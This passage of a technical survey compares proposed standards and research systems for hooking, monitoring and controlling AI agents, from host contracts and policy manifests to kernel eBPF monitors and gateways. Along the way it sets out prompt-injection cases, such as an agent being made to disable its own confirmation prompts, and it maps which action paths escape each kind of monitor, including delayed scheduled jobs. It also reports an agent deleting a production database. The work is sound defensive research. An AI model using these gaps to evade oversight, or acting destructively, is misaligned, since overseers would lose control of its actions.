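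The draft has a hook point, `PreToolInputModification`, for when a plugin is about to change a tool's input, but only Comprehensive hosts must support it. The draft also doesn't specify whether this check comes before or after `PreToolUse`. On a Standard host, another plugin's hook could change the command after the engine has approved it, which would break Ferrando's condition that nothing changes between the check and the act.

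The engine has no general way to change a command. A diagram in the draft includes "modify" among the host's possible responses, but a verdict can only be "allow", "deny" or "ask". An engine therefore could not turn `npm install` into `npm ci`, as Cursor's sample hook does, or remove a password from a command and let the rest run. When an engine denies a tool result, the host must redact or clean it, but the verdict has no place for the cleaned text. The host would therefore have to decide what to remove, which is the kind of security work the draft is supposed to keep out of hosts.

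In a smaller discrepancy, Křoustek and Corrons both count 19 hook points, but the draft's table has 20. The extra one is probably `PostAskResolution`, which reports the user's answer to an "ask". Křoustek leaves it out of the list of hooks for the Standard level, where the draft requires it. Gen may have added it late.

These faults are normal in a first draft, and most would take only a few sentences to fix, but they show why Křoustek considers a test suite for adapters as important as the specification. Gen had not published a test suite when it announced the draft.

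### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard launched on 27 May 2026 and is now part of the GenAI Security Project at OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity, co-created the standard. The project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the standard as defining how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies work through them.

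The newer standard almost certainly grew out of an earlier OWASP effort, the Agent Observability Standard. OWASP's pages for the earlier standard have the same three parts (hooks, tracing and inventory), and its *Inspect with AgBOM* has almost the same wording as an early page of the newer one.

The specification calls the two sides the observed agent and the guardian agent. The guardian corresponds to the AARTS engine, and it doesn't have to be an AI system. It could be a short program with fixed rules. The install would go through the following steps:

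1. The host and the guardian exchange a greeting in which they agree on a version and on optional features. The guardian may refuse the session if the host lacks a feature that its policy needs.
2. The host reports the start of the session and then the user's message.
3. The model requests the install, and the host sends the command in a `toolCallRequest`.
4. The guardian replies "allow", "deny", "modify", "ask" or "defer". With "modify", it could replace the command with `npm ci`.
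5. The host applies the reply. If the command runs, the host sends the output in a `toolCallResult`, which the guardian can also judge.

The Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks, of which the mandatory core requires six: session start, the user's message or another trigger, the tool call, its result, the agent's response and session end. The core also requires a chain of hashes over the steps of a session. If e*ₙ* is the record of step *n* and h*ₙ* is the hash after that step, then

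h*ₙ* = SHA-256(e*ₙ* ‖ h*ₙ₋₁*)

where ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. Anyone who deletes or reorders an old record changes every later hash, so the tampering shows. But the core only recommends that a record include a hash of the request itself. Without one, somebody could alter the stored text of a command and leave the chain intact. An optional profile for audits closes this gap.

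A host can implement any combination of six optional profiles. The tracing profile requires the host to report every step through OpenTelemetry or the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events. A denied install would then appear in the tools that a company's security team already uses.

Two more profiles cover an inventory of the agent's parts: its models, tools, MCP servers, memory stores, sources of knowledge and the other agents it works with. The host sends the inventory before the session's first real content. Under the dynamic version of the profile, the host also reports every change, so the guardian can object if an agent adds a banned MCP server halfway through a session. Without the dynamic version, the guardian would have only the original inventory.

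The provenance profile comes closest to filling the gap in the package case. It attaches an origin to each piece of data, with a `derived_from` field for its source material. In principle, the host could mark the package name as the model's own or as taken from a particular web page. The profile would suit research designs such as CaMeL, which track where data comes from as the agent works. In an ordinary host, though, the model reads everything together and produces a command, and nothing reveals which text it used. The host could list every source in the prompt or guess which ones the model used.

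The remaining profile adds stronger digital signatures.

The core is still changing. In June, contributors proposed turning three of its requirements into recommendations, including support for "modify". The change would make compliance easier for hosts that can only allow or deny, but a company could no longer assume that a compliant host will let its guardian remove a password from a command.

### How the two contracts compare

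| | AARTS | Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hook points | 20 | 16, plus wrapped MCP messages |
| Smallest compliant host | 2 hook points | 6 hooks, plus the greeting, hash chain and other core functions |
| Going further | Three fixed levels | Six optional profiles |
| Replies | Allow, deny, ask | Allow, deny, ask, modify, defer |
| Message format | Defines the fields and leaves the transport open | JSON-RPC 2.0, a common format for requests and replies |
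| Assembled prompt | Sent before each model request | No hook |
| Plugins and skills | A check before each one loads | No hook |
| Types of tool | Standard category on every call | Abstract capability, in the optional inventory |
| Origin of data | Flags about the tool call | Labels on individual fields, optional |
| Records | Recommends logs but no format | OpenTelemetry or OCSF, optional |

AARTS covers what goes into an agent better. It lets an engine inspect the whole prompt and stop a malicious skill before it loads. The Agent Control Standard defines the messages more precisely, so products from two vendors are more likely to connect. AARTS leaves enough undefined that two products could match on every field and still be unable to exchange an event.

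For the invented package, the smallest version of the Agent Control Standard is more useful than the smallest version of AARTS. In an interactive session, the Agent Control Standard's core gives the guardian the user's message and the results of earlier tool calls, so the guardian can search both for the package name. AARTS provides comparable information only at its Standard level and above. Neither contract solves the case where the user pastes in a page that mentions the package.

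AARTS and the Agent Control Standard also both have a gap in tracking work that moves from one host to another, the problem that Fogel raises. Neither requires a shared label like the one the monitor in Ferrando's test depended on. AARTS has an identifier for the session and another that links a sub-agent to its parent, but none for a task that passes between unrelated hosts. The core of the Agent Control Standard also identifies sessions and agents rather than shared tasks.

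### Who has implemented them

No major host appears to implement either contract. Gen's own open-source monitor, Sage, works without AARTS support in hosts. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents*, it uses the hooks that Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw already have, and Gen Digital's code includes a separate connector for each. As of April 2026, Gen Digital (2026) listed intercepting MCP tool calls as not yet implemented, although AARTS requires even a Basic host to report them. Cursor has a dedicated hook for these calls, so the gap there was probably in Gen's connector rather than in the host.

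The Agent Control Standard began as a document without working software. An early roadmap left instrumenting agents to version 1, and an agent that supports "deny" and "modify" to version 3. At launch, work on coding agents was still in progress.

Joch, a platform for running agents, comes closest to being a host with native support. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)* claims support for every hook in the older Agent Observability Standard. In its example, a customer-support agent is about to create a refund ticket. A guardian can block the ticket because nobody has approved it, or remove the customer's personal details and let it through. This suggests that developers can build such a contract into a host if they want to, but the only evidence is Joch's own documentation, and the older standard gives a guardian just three possible replies.

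Joch's event also includes the agent's stated reason for acting, "Customer is eligible for refund." This reason is only text from the model, so if a malicious message has misled the model, the reason may be wrong in the same way as the action.

Adapters for the newer standard provide more detailed evidence. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) proposed in June to connect Claude Code, Cursor and NVIDIA's agent toolkit to a guardian through configuration alone. The first version came with 40 passing tests. A reviewer, Rock Lambros, compared its messages with the standard's schema and found that a guardian enforcing the schema would have rejected every request. The tests had passed because the example guardian expected the same wrong format.

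A later run with a real Gemini model exposed a worse fault in the NVIDIA adapter, which was omitting the arguments from every tool call. The guardian therefore received a shell call with no command in it and allowed an `rm -rf`. When the guardian rewrote a command, the toolkit still ran the original. bar-capsule fixed both faults and wrote 48 tests of the core requirements. The episode supports Křoustek's view of test suites, because people who knew the standard well had produced adapters that looked compliant but did not protect anything.

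Another fault shows why AARTS's tool categories are useful. The example guardian had a rule for destructive commands in tools named `Bash` or `Shell`. In the NVIDIA configuration, the tool was named `shell`, in lowercase, so the rule never ran.

Waiting for a guardian also slows the agent down. Another reviewer pointed out that if an agent made 20 tool calls, with a one-second check before and after each, the user would wait an extra 40 seconds. The AARTS draft has many more points where the host can wait for a guardian, and at one of them the host sends the entire prompt.

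The adapters also have limits that only the companies that make the hosts can remove. Cursor does not supply some of the data that the standard requires when a sub-agent finishes. A revision made after Lambros's review filled the gap with invented values that passed the schema check but meant nothing, and bar-capsule then dropped the event. The standard also lets a guardian block the agent's final response, but Claude Code and Cursor send the event for that response after the user has received it, and NVIDIA's toolkit sends the event without waiting for the guardian's reply.

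## The case for standardising policies and controllers instead of hosts

A contract like AARTS works only if host makers change their products, and no major host appears to have adopted one. Two other proposals standardise parts that a customer or security vendor can build without waiting for host makers. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification standardises the policy, so that a company can write a rule once and apply it to many agents. Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) standardises the requirements for the controller, the system that checks an agent's actions and blocks forbidden ones. AARM lets each vendor decide how to connect the controller to a host.

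### A policy that moves between agents

Microsoft released its specification on 2 June 2026, six days after the Agent Control Standard launched, according to Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (2026). It is part of Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, labels the specification a public preview.

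Microsoft says its customers were scattering their rules across prompts, application code and framework hooks. A model can ignore a rule in its prompt. Resilient Cyber describes a Cursor agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds and could still list the safety rules it had broken. Code inside a framework can enforce a rule, but developers have to rewrite it for every other framework. General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent, which evaluates rules written in a language called Rego, give consistent answers but don't define when to check an agent or what information to check.

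Microsoft's specification supplies those definitions through a manifest, a configuration file that binds policies to eight points in the agent's work: start-up, user input, before and after a model call, before and after a tool call, final output and shutdown. At each point the host calls a library, which builds a standard input, gathers evidence from any classifiers or lookups in the manifest, runs the policy engine and returns a verdict. The host then carries out the verdict.

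Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to outsiders. This is a shortened version of the manifest, with comments added:

```yaml
tools:
  send_email:
    clearance: internal        # a label the rule can use
    type: Tool
    id: send_email
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:               # check before the tool runs
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
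    policy:
      id: no_outside_mail
policies:
  no_outside_mail:
    type: rego
    query: data.email_agent.verdict
    bundle: ./policy           # the folder that holds the rule
```

Suppose the model requests an email to a customer. The host passes the library a snapshot, its description of the current situation, and the library gives the policy engine an input like this:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
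  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "to": "buyer@customer.example" }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "tool_call": {
      "id": "t1",
      "name": "send_email",
      "args": { "to": "buyer@customer.example" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": {},
  "tool": { "name": "send_email", "clearance": "internal" }
}
```

The rule finds an outside address and returns a verdict, here with an optional reason:

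```json
{ "decision": "deny", "reason": "external_recipient" }
```

The host must then drop the call. The launch version also included "allow", "warn" and "escalate". With "warn", the host may proceed but should record or show the warning. With "escalate", it must send the request to an approver, or block it if there is none. A later version added "transform", which replaces the content, for example with a redacted copy.

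Microsoft runs this manifest from a Python program and a Node program, and both return "deny". This is a modest test of portability because both programs load the same compiled library and receive the same snapshot. Hosts differ earlier, when each turns its own events into a snapshot. This manifest is written for a tool called `send_email` with its arguments at `$.tool_call.args`. If another host uses different names, someone has to write an adapter or edit the manifest.

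### What happens when the host leaves something out

The library keeps no state between calls, so the snapshot has to contain all the session information the policy needs, including earlier tool calls and approvals.

Policies are easier to test because the same manifest, snapshot and evidence always give the same verdict. A security team can save snapshots and try a new policy on them before deploying it. Microsoft (2026) promotes this in an August tutorial as a way to test controls without the model's variability. The evidence can still vary, since a classifier built on a language model may judge the same text differently from one run to the next. The library's logs omit tool arguments by default, so a company that wants to replay a real incident has to save the snapshots itself.

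The disadvantage is that the host has to do the remembering. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is safe until the agent reads a confidential document. The project's technical overview, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, describes labels that a policy can use to connect the two events:

1. The agent reads the document, and the host sends the result to the library.
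2. The policy allows the result and returns the label "confidential".
3. The host stores the label with the data.
4. When the agent later tries to post to Slack, the host includes the label in the new snapshot.
5. The policy compares the label with the clearance of the Slack tool and denies the post.

If the host loses the label at step 3 or 4, the snapshot looks like one from a session in which the agent never opened the document. No policy can distinguish the two sessions. Ferrando proved this limit for any monitor with an incomplete view.

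The library fails closed, returning "deny" if the policy or the evidence-gathering breaks. But a missing fact may not count as a failure. In Rego, a condition that refers to an absent field is undefined, so a rule that blocks confidential posts would not fire, and a policy that allows by default would let the post through. A careful author can write the policy to deny whenever the field is absent, but that doesn't help if the host doesn't track labels and always sends an empty list.

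For the invented package, `quick-auth-utils`, a manifest could include a lookup that finds the publication date, which no host reports. The snapshot would still have to show whether the user named the package. On Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, whoever builds the snapshot would have to search the transcript for the name, as adapters do now. Microsoft's specification makes the rule portable, but each host still needs its own way of supplying the facts.

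### AARM's requirements for a controller

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) makes the controller responsible for keeping a record of the session. It sets nine requirements, each paired with a test. The first six are mandatory, and the other three are recommended for a higher level of conformance.

| Requirement | What the controller does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
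| 1. Interception | Stops an action before it has any effect | Submit a forbidden action; it must not run |
| 2. Context | Keeps the earlier actions, the sensitivity of the data read and, if available, the user's request | Run several actions; each check must receive the earlier ones |
| 3. Evaluation | Applies both fixed rules and rules that depend on the session | Try one policy of each type |
| 4. Decisions | Can allow, deny, modify, defer or require approval | Trigger all five |
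| 5. Receipts | Signs a record of every action | Check the fields and the signature |
| 6. Identity | Records the person, service account, agent, session and role | Submit actions as different people |
| 7. Drift (recommended) | Measures how far an action is from the user's request | Move away from the request gradually; the controller must escalate or defer |
| 8. Telemetry (recommended) | Exports events to the company's security tools | Check that the events arrive in the right format |
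| 9. Least privilege (recommended) | Issues credentials that cover only the current action | Try to write with a credential issued for reading |

#### Session context

In Errico's example, a user asks for a summary of third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email someone at a partner company. The agent has permission to do both, but together they could leak customer data. The controller can catch this because it updates its record after every action:

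C*ₙ* = C*ₙ₋₁* ∪ {a*ₙ*, o*ₙ*, δ*ₙ*}

Here C*ₙ* is the session context after action *n*, a*ₙ* is the action, o*ₙ* is its output, and δ*ₙ* is what the controller infers from them, such as that the output contained personal data. A rule can then deny email to outside addresses once the context includes personal data. Under AARM, the controller recorded that fact when the query ran, whereas Microsoft's design would need the host to report it.

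The rule is crude because, after the customer query, it blocks every outside email in the session, even one that only reschedules a meeting. A more precise rule would have to trace customer data into the email's text, which Errico lists as an unsolved problem because the model can summarise or paraphrase what it reads. AARM also specifies that when the controller cannot classify data, it should treat that data as highly sensitive, so poor labelling will tend to block legitimate work rather than cause leaks.

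#### Deferring and asking for approval

Two of AARM's five decisions pause an action. "Require approval" holds it until a person approves it, and "defer" holds it until more information arrives from a person or another system. For example, "defer" might apply when an agent starts replacing a company's passwords outside the usual maintenance window and nothing in the session explains why.

A controller must defer an action when a rule needs context that the session doesn't yet contain, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when its confidence score, if it has one, is too low. It must also defer any later action that depends on the deferred one. To limit the backlog, it denies an action that waits too long and refuses new ones once too many are waiting.

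Deferring when information is missing is a better default than leaving each policy's author to decide what happens, but it works only when the controller can detect the gap. Suppose the agent reads some public files through the controller and the customer database through a tool that the controller doesn't cover, then tries to send an email. The context lists only public data and has no empty fields, so the controller doesn't defer and the email goes out.

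AARM's pauses also fit poorly with existing hooks. Of the three hosts compared earlier, only Claude Code has a "defer" reply to a tool call, and it works only in non-interactive sessions, which pause at the call and can resume later. Elsewhere, a controller can imitate "defer" by delaying its answer, but if the answer takes too long, Claude Code runs the call by default, whereas AARM requires a denial.

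#### Receipts

A receipt records the action, the session context at the time, the identities involved, the decision and its reason, and the result. The controller signs it, so anyone with the public key can later check that nobody has altered it. After a leak, investigators could find out which rule allowed an email and what the controller had on record at the time.

A signature can reveal that a receipt was changed, but not that one is missing. Someone with access to the store could delete the receipt for a single email, and the signatures on the other receipts would remain valid. A hash chain like the one in the Agent Control Standard would reveal the deletion. Errico recommends such a chain for the session context, but leaves chained receipt storage to future work.

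#### Measuring drift

The drift requirement addresses agents that wander from their task without being attacked. In Errico's example, a user wants help preparing for a client meeting. The agent reads the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, looks up the competitor and ends up accessing confidential strategy documents, with a plausible reason for each step.

To detect this, the controller converts the user's request r₀ and the current action a*ₙ* into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes

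d(r₀, a*ₙ*) = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(a*ₙ*))

The result is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Errico sets no threshold and reports no experiment, so companies must find a workable value themselves. The measure may also miss attacks that stay close to the task. "Email the sales report to leadership" and "email the sales report to a partner" have nearly the same meaning, but the second leaks the report.

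#### Differences between the texts

AARM's texts contain inconsistencies that matter for product testing. The paper prohibits any mode that skips the policy check after a failure, but its description of controllers built into an agent's code treats failing open as an available setting. The paper also requires a receipt to identify the person, the service account, the agent, the session and the role. A shorter web version, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), requires only the agent's identity, so a vendor could satisfy that version and fail the paper's requirement.

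### Two research designs with a common event

Microsoft and AARM do not specify how a controller should represent actions from very different agents. Two research projects have built and tested common event formats for this purpose.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts each screen tap, API call or tool call into a record in a common format, called an AgentEvent. Its nine fields are the session, agent, channel, type of action, target, content, origin of the data, additional context and time. A shared enforcement point checks each event before the action takes effect.

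The enforcement point also tracks where data came from. Suppose one agent looks up a phone number in the user's contacts, a second copies it into a calendar note, and a third puts it in an email. OpenAgentFlow records the number when the lookup returns it. It then finds the same number in the email, even if the spacing has changed, and applies the rule for contact data. It doesn't rely on agents to report where a value came from, because a manipulated agent could report a false source.

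| Test | Correct decisions | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases written by the researchers | 94.0% | 95.3% | 7.8% |
| 1,220 cases from a public benchmark | 97.6% | 96.6% | 2.0% |
| 98 live runs on an Android emulator | 90.8% | 82.5% | 3.5% |

The first test shows little advantage for the new format. AgentSpec, an earlier rule system, got 93.0% right when given the session history, a difference of three cases. The benchmark is more informative. OpenAgentFlow applies simple rules first and sends 41% of the actions to a language model for a final decision. When the same model judged every action directly, it caught seven more of the 352 unsafe actions but stopped 99 safe ones, compared with OpenAgentFlow's 17. In the live runs, which are the closest to real use, more than one attack in six got through.

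Ferrando also leaves the choice of rule language open. Some safety rules are easiest to write in temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events, and others as ordinary programs. In Ferrando's design, adapters turn activity in LangGraph, MCP and a protocol for communication between agents into common events. Each monitor receives only the fields it needs, in its own format. The system translates the monitors' results into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error" before combining them. A company can therefore replace one monitor with another without changing the connection to the host.

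Ferrando tested two monitors together on an agent that responds to computer incidents. The first used temporal logic to allow a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. The second was a program that checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. The test had 34 scripted tool requests, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six ran. Each monitor alone let two through, and the pair stopped all six without blocking a safe request. The temporal monitor missed a bad destination because it didn't receive destinations, and the report monitor missed an out-of-date approval because it didn't receive approvals.

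Like Ferrando's approval test, this one is too small to give error rates, but it shows that the parts work together. Translating events for the temporal monitor took 57 lines of code and connecting it took another 76, so a common event format reduces the integration work but doesn't eliminate it. The monitoring delay was small. Attaching one monitor to a trivial LangGraph program increased its running time from 0.22 to 1.33 milliseconds, though that monitor did no real checking.

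The monitor applies the six-step limit by counting the events it receives. If an adapter drops routine events, an old approval appears more recent, and the monitor may permit a repair that it would otherwise reject. A common format cannot fix this, because two adapters can follow it exactly and still lead the monitor to different verdicts.

### All of these designs need somewhere to attach

Proponents largely concede that a portable policy or a well-specified controller is useless if the host gives it no way to intervene. Microsoft attaches its library to frameworks' existing hooks, and Chen and colleagues limit their guarantee to actions that pass through code they have instrumented.

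Errico is the most explicit, and AARM does not leave the host interface entirely open. For agents that run on a vendor's own servers, the paper lists what the vendor has to provide:

- a hook that holds every tool call until the controller answers
- support for all five decisions
- the tool, operation, arguments, user and session
- a way to export receipts
- an option to block the action if the controller doesn't answer

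This is a small host contract, although AARM defines no message format for it. If the vendor offers no hooks, customers can only press the vendor to add them. Errico calls this a collective action problem because vendors have little reason to build hooks until customers demand them, and customers need a standard before they can say what to demand.

The objection is weaker for many other agents. Most of the coding agents in the *agentseam* comparison already let a hook block a tool call. A developer who builds an agent with a framework can add a controller directly. A company can also route an agent's MCP traffic through a gateway, a server that checks each call on its way to the tool. This usually requires changing only the tool's address in the agent's settings, but shell commands bypass the gateway, and it receives the user's request only if the host sends it.

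Controllers can therefore often attach to a host already, which is enough for rules that depend only on the action, such as a ban on `rm -rf`. For rules that depend on the session, a controller can record the tool calls that pass through it, but it needs the host to supply what the user asked for and which documents or web pages entered the prompt. Microsoft's snapshot can hold this information but doesn't require the host to supply it. AARTS and the Agent Control Standard define many of the missing facts. A host that adopted either could use its events to fill the snapshot, so the two approaches are more complementary than their separate specifications suggest.

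When a host offers no hooks, a company can still put checks in the tools it owns. Its mail server, for example, could refuse messages from the agent to outside addresses, which would enforce Microsoft's email rule on any agent that uses the server. But the server would have no record of the customer query, so it could not apply AARM's more selective rule. It would have to block all outside email from the agent or none.

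## The case for watching agents from the operating system and the network

The contracts, policies and controllers described so far mostly depend on the host to report what an agent is about to do. A host may have no event for an action, as Codex had none for web searches in May. Faulty code can omit part of the report, as when an adapter for NVIDIA's toolkit sent shell calls to the guardian without the commands. An attacker may also gain control of the host.

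Hernández and Lo Prete of Sysdig, which sells operating-system-level monitoring, stress this last risk in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (2026). They point out that coding agents usually have all the permissions of the user who started them, and that an agent's approval prompts and sandbox run in the same process as the agent. A manipulated agent may therefore turn off the controls that should restrain it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 vulnerability of this kind in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. The agent read a file containing instructions that made it switch off its confirmation prompts and then run the attacker's command.

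A monitor in the operating system can observe an agent's actions without the host's report, because any program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. The program has to make these requests, called system calls, whichever tool the model chose and however the attacker worded the instruction.

System calls also reveal activity inside a tool call. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a session in which an agent completed five loops in ten seconds and ran one shell command in each. The developer saw a single response, but the kernel log contained 64 program launches.

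### How kernel monitoring works

Most of the new tools use eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small monitoring programs into the kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe the mechanism:

1. A privileged process submits the program. The kernel's verifier rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use memory safely.
2. The kernel attaches the program to a hook point of its own, such as the start of a process or the opening of a file.
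3. Each time that event occurs, the program runs and reads details such as the process number and the file.
4. The program sends a record to ordinary software outside the kernel, which can store or analyse it.

Some kernel hook points only let a monitor observe operations. Others let it refuse an operation before it takes effect, so a kernel monitor can also be an enforcement point. An attacker who controls the kernel or the process that loads the monitor can defeat the monitor.

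The monitor first has to find the agent, because nothing in the operating system's list of processes marks a program as an AI agent. According to Hernández and Lo Prete, Claude Code runs as a Bun program, Gemini CLI as a Node.js script and Codex as a program written in Rust. They had to work out how to recognise each one, so kernel monitoring still requires work specific to each host. Once the monitor finds the agent, it can follow every process the agent starts.

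*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitoring from the operating system catches violations that a check on tool calls would miss. The paper's system enforces rules such as "run tests before committing" inside the Linux kernel. It detected 77% of 114 simulated rule violations, while three systems that work at the level of tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. The systems did about equally well when a tool call broke the rule directly. ActPlane's lead came mainly from violations inside scripts and other programs, which made up two-thirds of the test. The gap would therefore be smaller for an agent that mostly acts through direct tool calls.

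Monitoring causes a modest slowdown. ActPlane increased running time by 1.9% on replayed agent work and by up to 8.4% on a much heavier load, compiling the Linux kernel. Agent-Warden, which records links between processes and files without blocking anything, added 0.2% to 3.5%.

### What a gateway can read

The gateways described earlier check an agent's calls to MCP servers and can read each request's tool name, arguments and headers.

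A gateway between the agent and its model can read more. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that compares each tool call the model proposes with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance agent reads a planning document that contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts. A second language model flags the deletion as something the user never requested, and the gateway replaces the first model's response with a denial.

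The gateway gets this context, which a kernel monitor lacks, without a hook in the host. But it can evaluate only traffic that passes through it in a form it supports. Google's checkpoint, for example, doesn't evaluate streamed responses.

### guardscope's comparison of placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, made the most systematic attempt to establish what each placement covers. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight placements for a control:

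- no control at all
- a basic gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP
- the same gateway, with direct network access blocked
- that arrangement, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway
- the host's own permission system
- the host's permission system plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the host's process
- the kernel

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out which paths each placement would check, based on its design. With no control, no paths are checked. The three placements with controls inside the host have identical ratings, so they share a column here.

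| Path | Basic gateway | Gateway, direct network blocked | Same, plus local tool servers | Controls in the host | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the host's memory | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the host process itself | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program started by a tool call | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | Blocked | No | Yes |
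| Request to a local helper service | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tool server call over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server call over local pipes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server call over another local channel | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server call made inside another tool | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to a subagent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
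| Job handed to a scheduler or system service | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | No | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the host | No | No | No | No | Yes |

By this analysis, a basic gateway reliably checks one path, a host's permission system checks five, and the kernel checks 13. Only the kernel covers five of the paths, and its coverage of one of those, scheduled jobs, depends on the deployment. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use placements with narrower coverage than the kernel, and gateways were the largest group.

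The figure of five depends on how one draws the categories. Toyoda and colleagues rate operations by the host process itself as unchecked by controls in the host, and give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example. But a hook can check a request to use those tools before they run. Although the hook can't observe the resulting system calls, checking the request may be enough to enforce a rule such as "don't edit this file".

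Toyoda and colleagues also conclude that combining placements below the kernel gives a monitor more information without adding coverage. That is true of those five paths but too strong as a general claim, because a network block stops direct connections that the host's permission system misses. A company that uses both is better protected than with either one. The list of paths may also be incomplete, since the researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models and offer no proof that it covers everything.

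#### What the runs confirmed

guardscope also tests real products. It makes an agent host carry out 15 scripted actions, with no language model involved, so every run is the same. Before each run, it submits an action that the control must refuse, to make sure that enforcement is working. A separate eBPF sensor records what happens in the kernel. guardscope then compares this record with the control's own log and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block. If a control reports a denial, guardscope looks for signs in the kernel record that the action happened anyway.

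The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: operations by the host process, direct network connections, tool server calls over HTTP, and tool server calls over local pipes. The results matched the design analysis for these four, and the other 11 remain untested. An action counts as "checked" if it reaches the control, even if the control then makes the wrong decision.

In the run that combined the host's permission system with Microsoft's gateway, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including starting programs, writing files and reading credentials, took effect unchecked.

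ActPlane, the only kernel product tested, recorded seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and killed a program in the seventh. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action because it had no hooks for them. The 13 paths are therefore the most that monitoring from the kernel could cover, and a particular product may cover much less. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions that the researchers mention.

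The host and gateway controls covered the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

### What kernel events leave out

A kernel event might show that process 4131 opened a file, but not which tool or agent session was involved, or why. The sensor guardscope used also recorded unrelated programs on the same machine, and it didn't capture the content that programs sent or received. Some eBPF tools reduce the noise by following only the agent's processes, but they still have to infer what each operation was for.

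Installing the invented package `quick-auth-utils` produces the same kind of kernel events as installing a package the user asked for. The system calls differ only when the package's own code does something unusual, such as reading a password file.

Missing context also makes a refusal less useful to the agent. ActPlane normally explains which rule the agent broke and how to comply. With these explanations, the agent complied after 98% of detected violations. When Zheng and colleagues replaced them with a generic error, compliance fell to 31%.

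The developers of Falco, a widely used open-source tool for kernel monitoring, have added a host hook called Prempti. CNCF, which hosts Falco, explains in *Introducing Prempti* (2026) that Claude Code sends Prempti the tool's name, the command and the working directory before each tool call runs. Prempti can then allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If the agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives both commands but no record of what the program does, so CNCF still recommends kernel monitoring for that.

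A kernel monitor is also limited to the machine it runs on. In a safety test, ActPlane failed to stop some unsafe actions that changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service, where it had no suitable hook. Customers usually can't install a kernel monitor on a vendor's servers, so this approach offers little for agents that run there. Developers' own machines may run an unsupported operating system. Argus, the defence built by Kashyap and colleagues, runs only on Linux, and they report that macOS and Windows don't yet offer the eBPF features it needs.

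A monitor can use host events to interpret what an agent is doing and system events to catch activity the host does not report. To use both together, it has to work out which system calls belong to which tool call.

### Joining host and system events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this without the host's help. It copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the host's software encrypts or decrypts them. It also records system calls and matches them to the messages using three clues: whether a process descends from the agent, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a file name, address or command from the response appears in the system call.

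In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. The test shows that the method can work, but one staged attack isn't enough to measure how often it matches the wrong events. AgentSight slowed three coding jobs by an average of 2.9%.

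*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a delayed attack to illustrate a weakness of matching by time. A compromised agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. By then the agent has exited, and the system's scheduler starts the script. The new process doesn't descend from the agent, and the model's response is far outside the time window.

AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model an identifier, called a `chain_id`, and stores it in the kernel. Any process the agent starts inherits the identifier. When that process writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the identifier to the file, and any process that later opens the file receives it too. In the test, the identifier linked the delayed connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In a second test, AgentLoupe traced a malicious command in one session to a file that an agent had altered in an earlier session.

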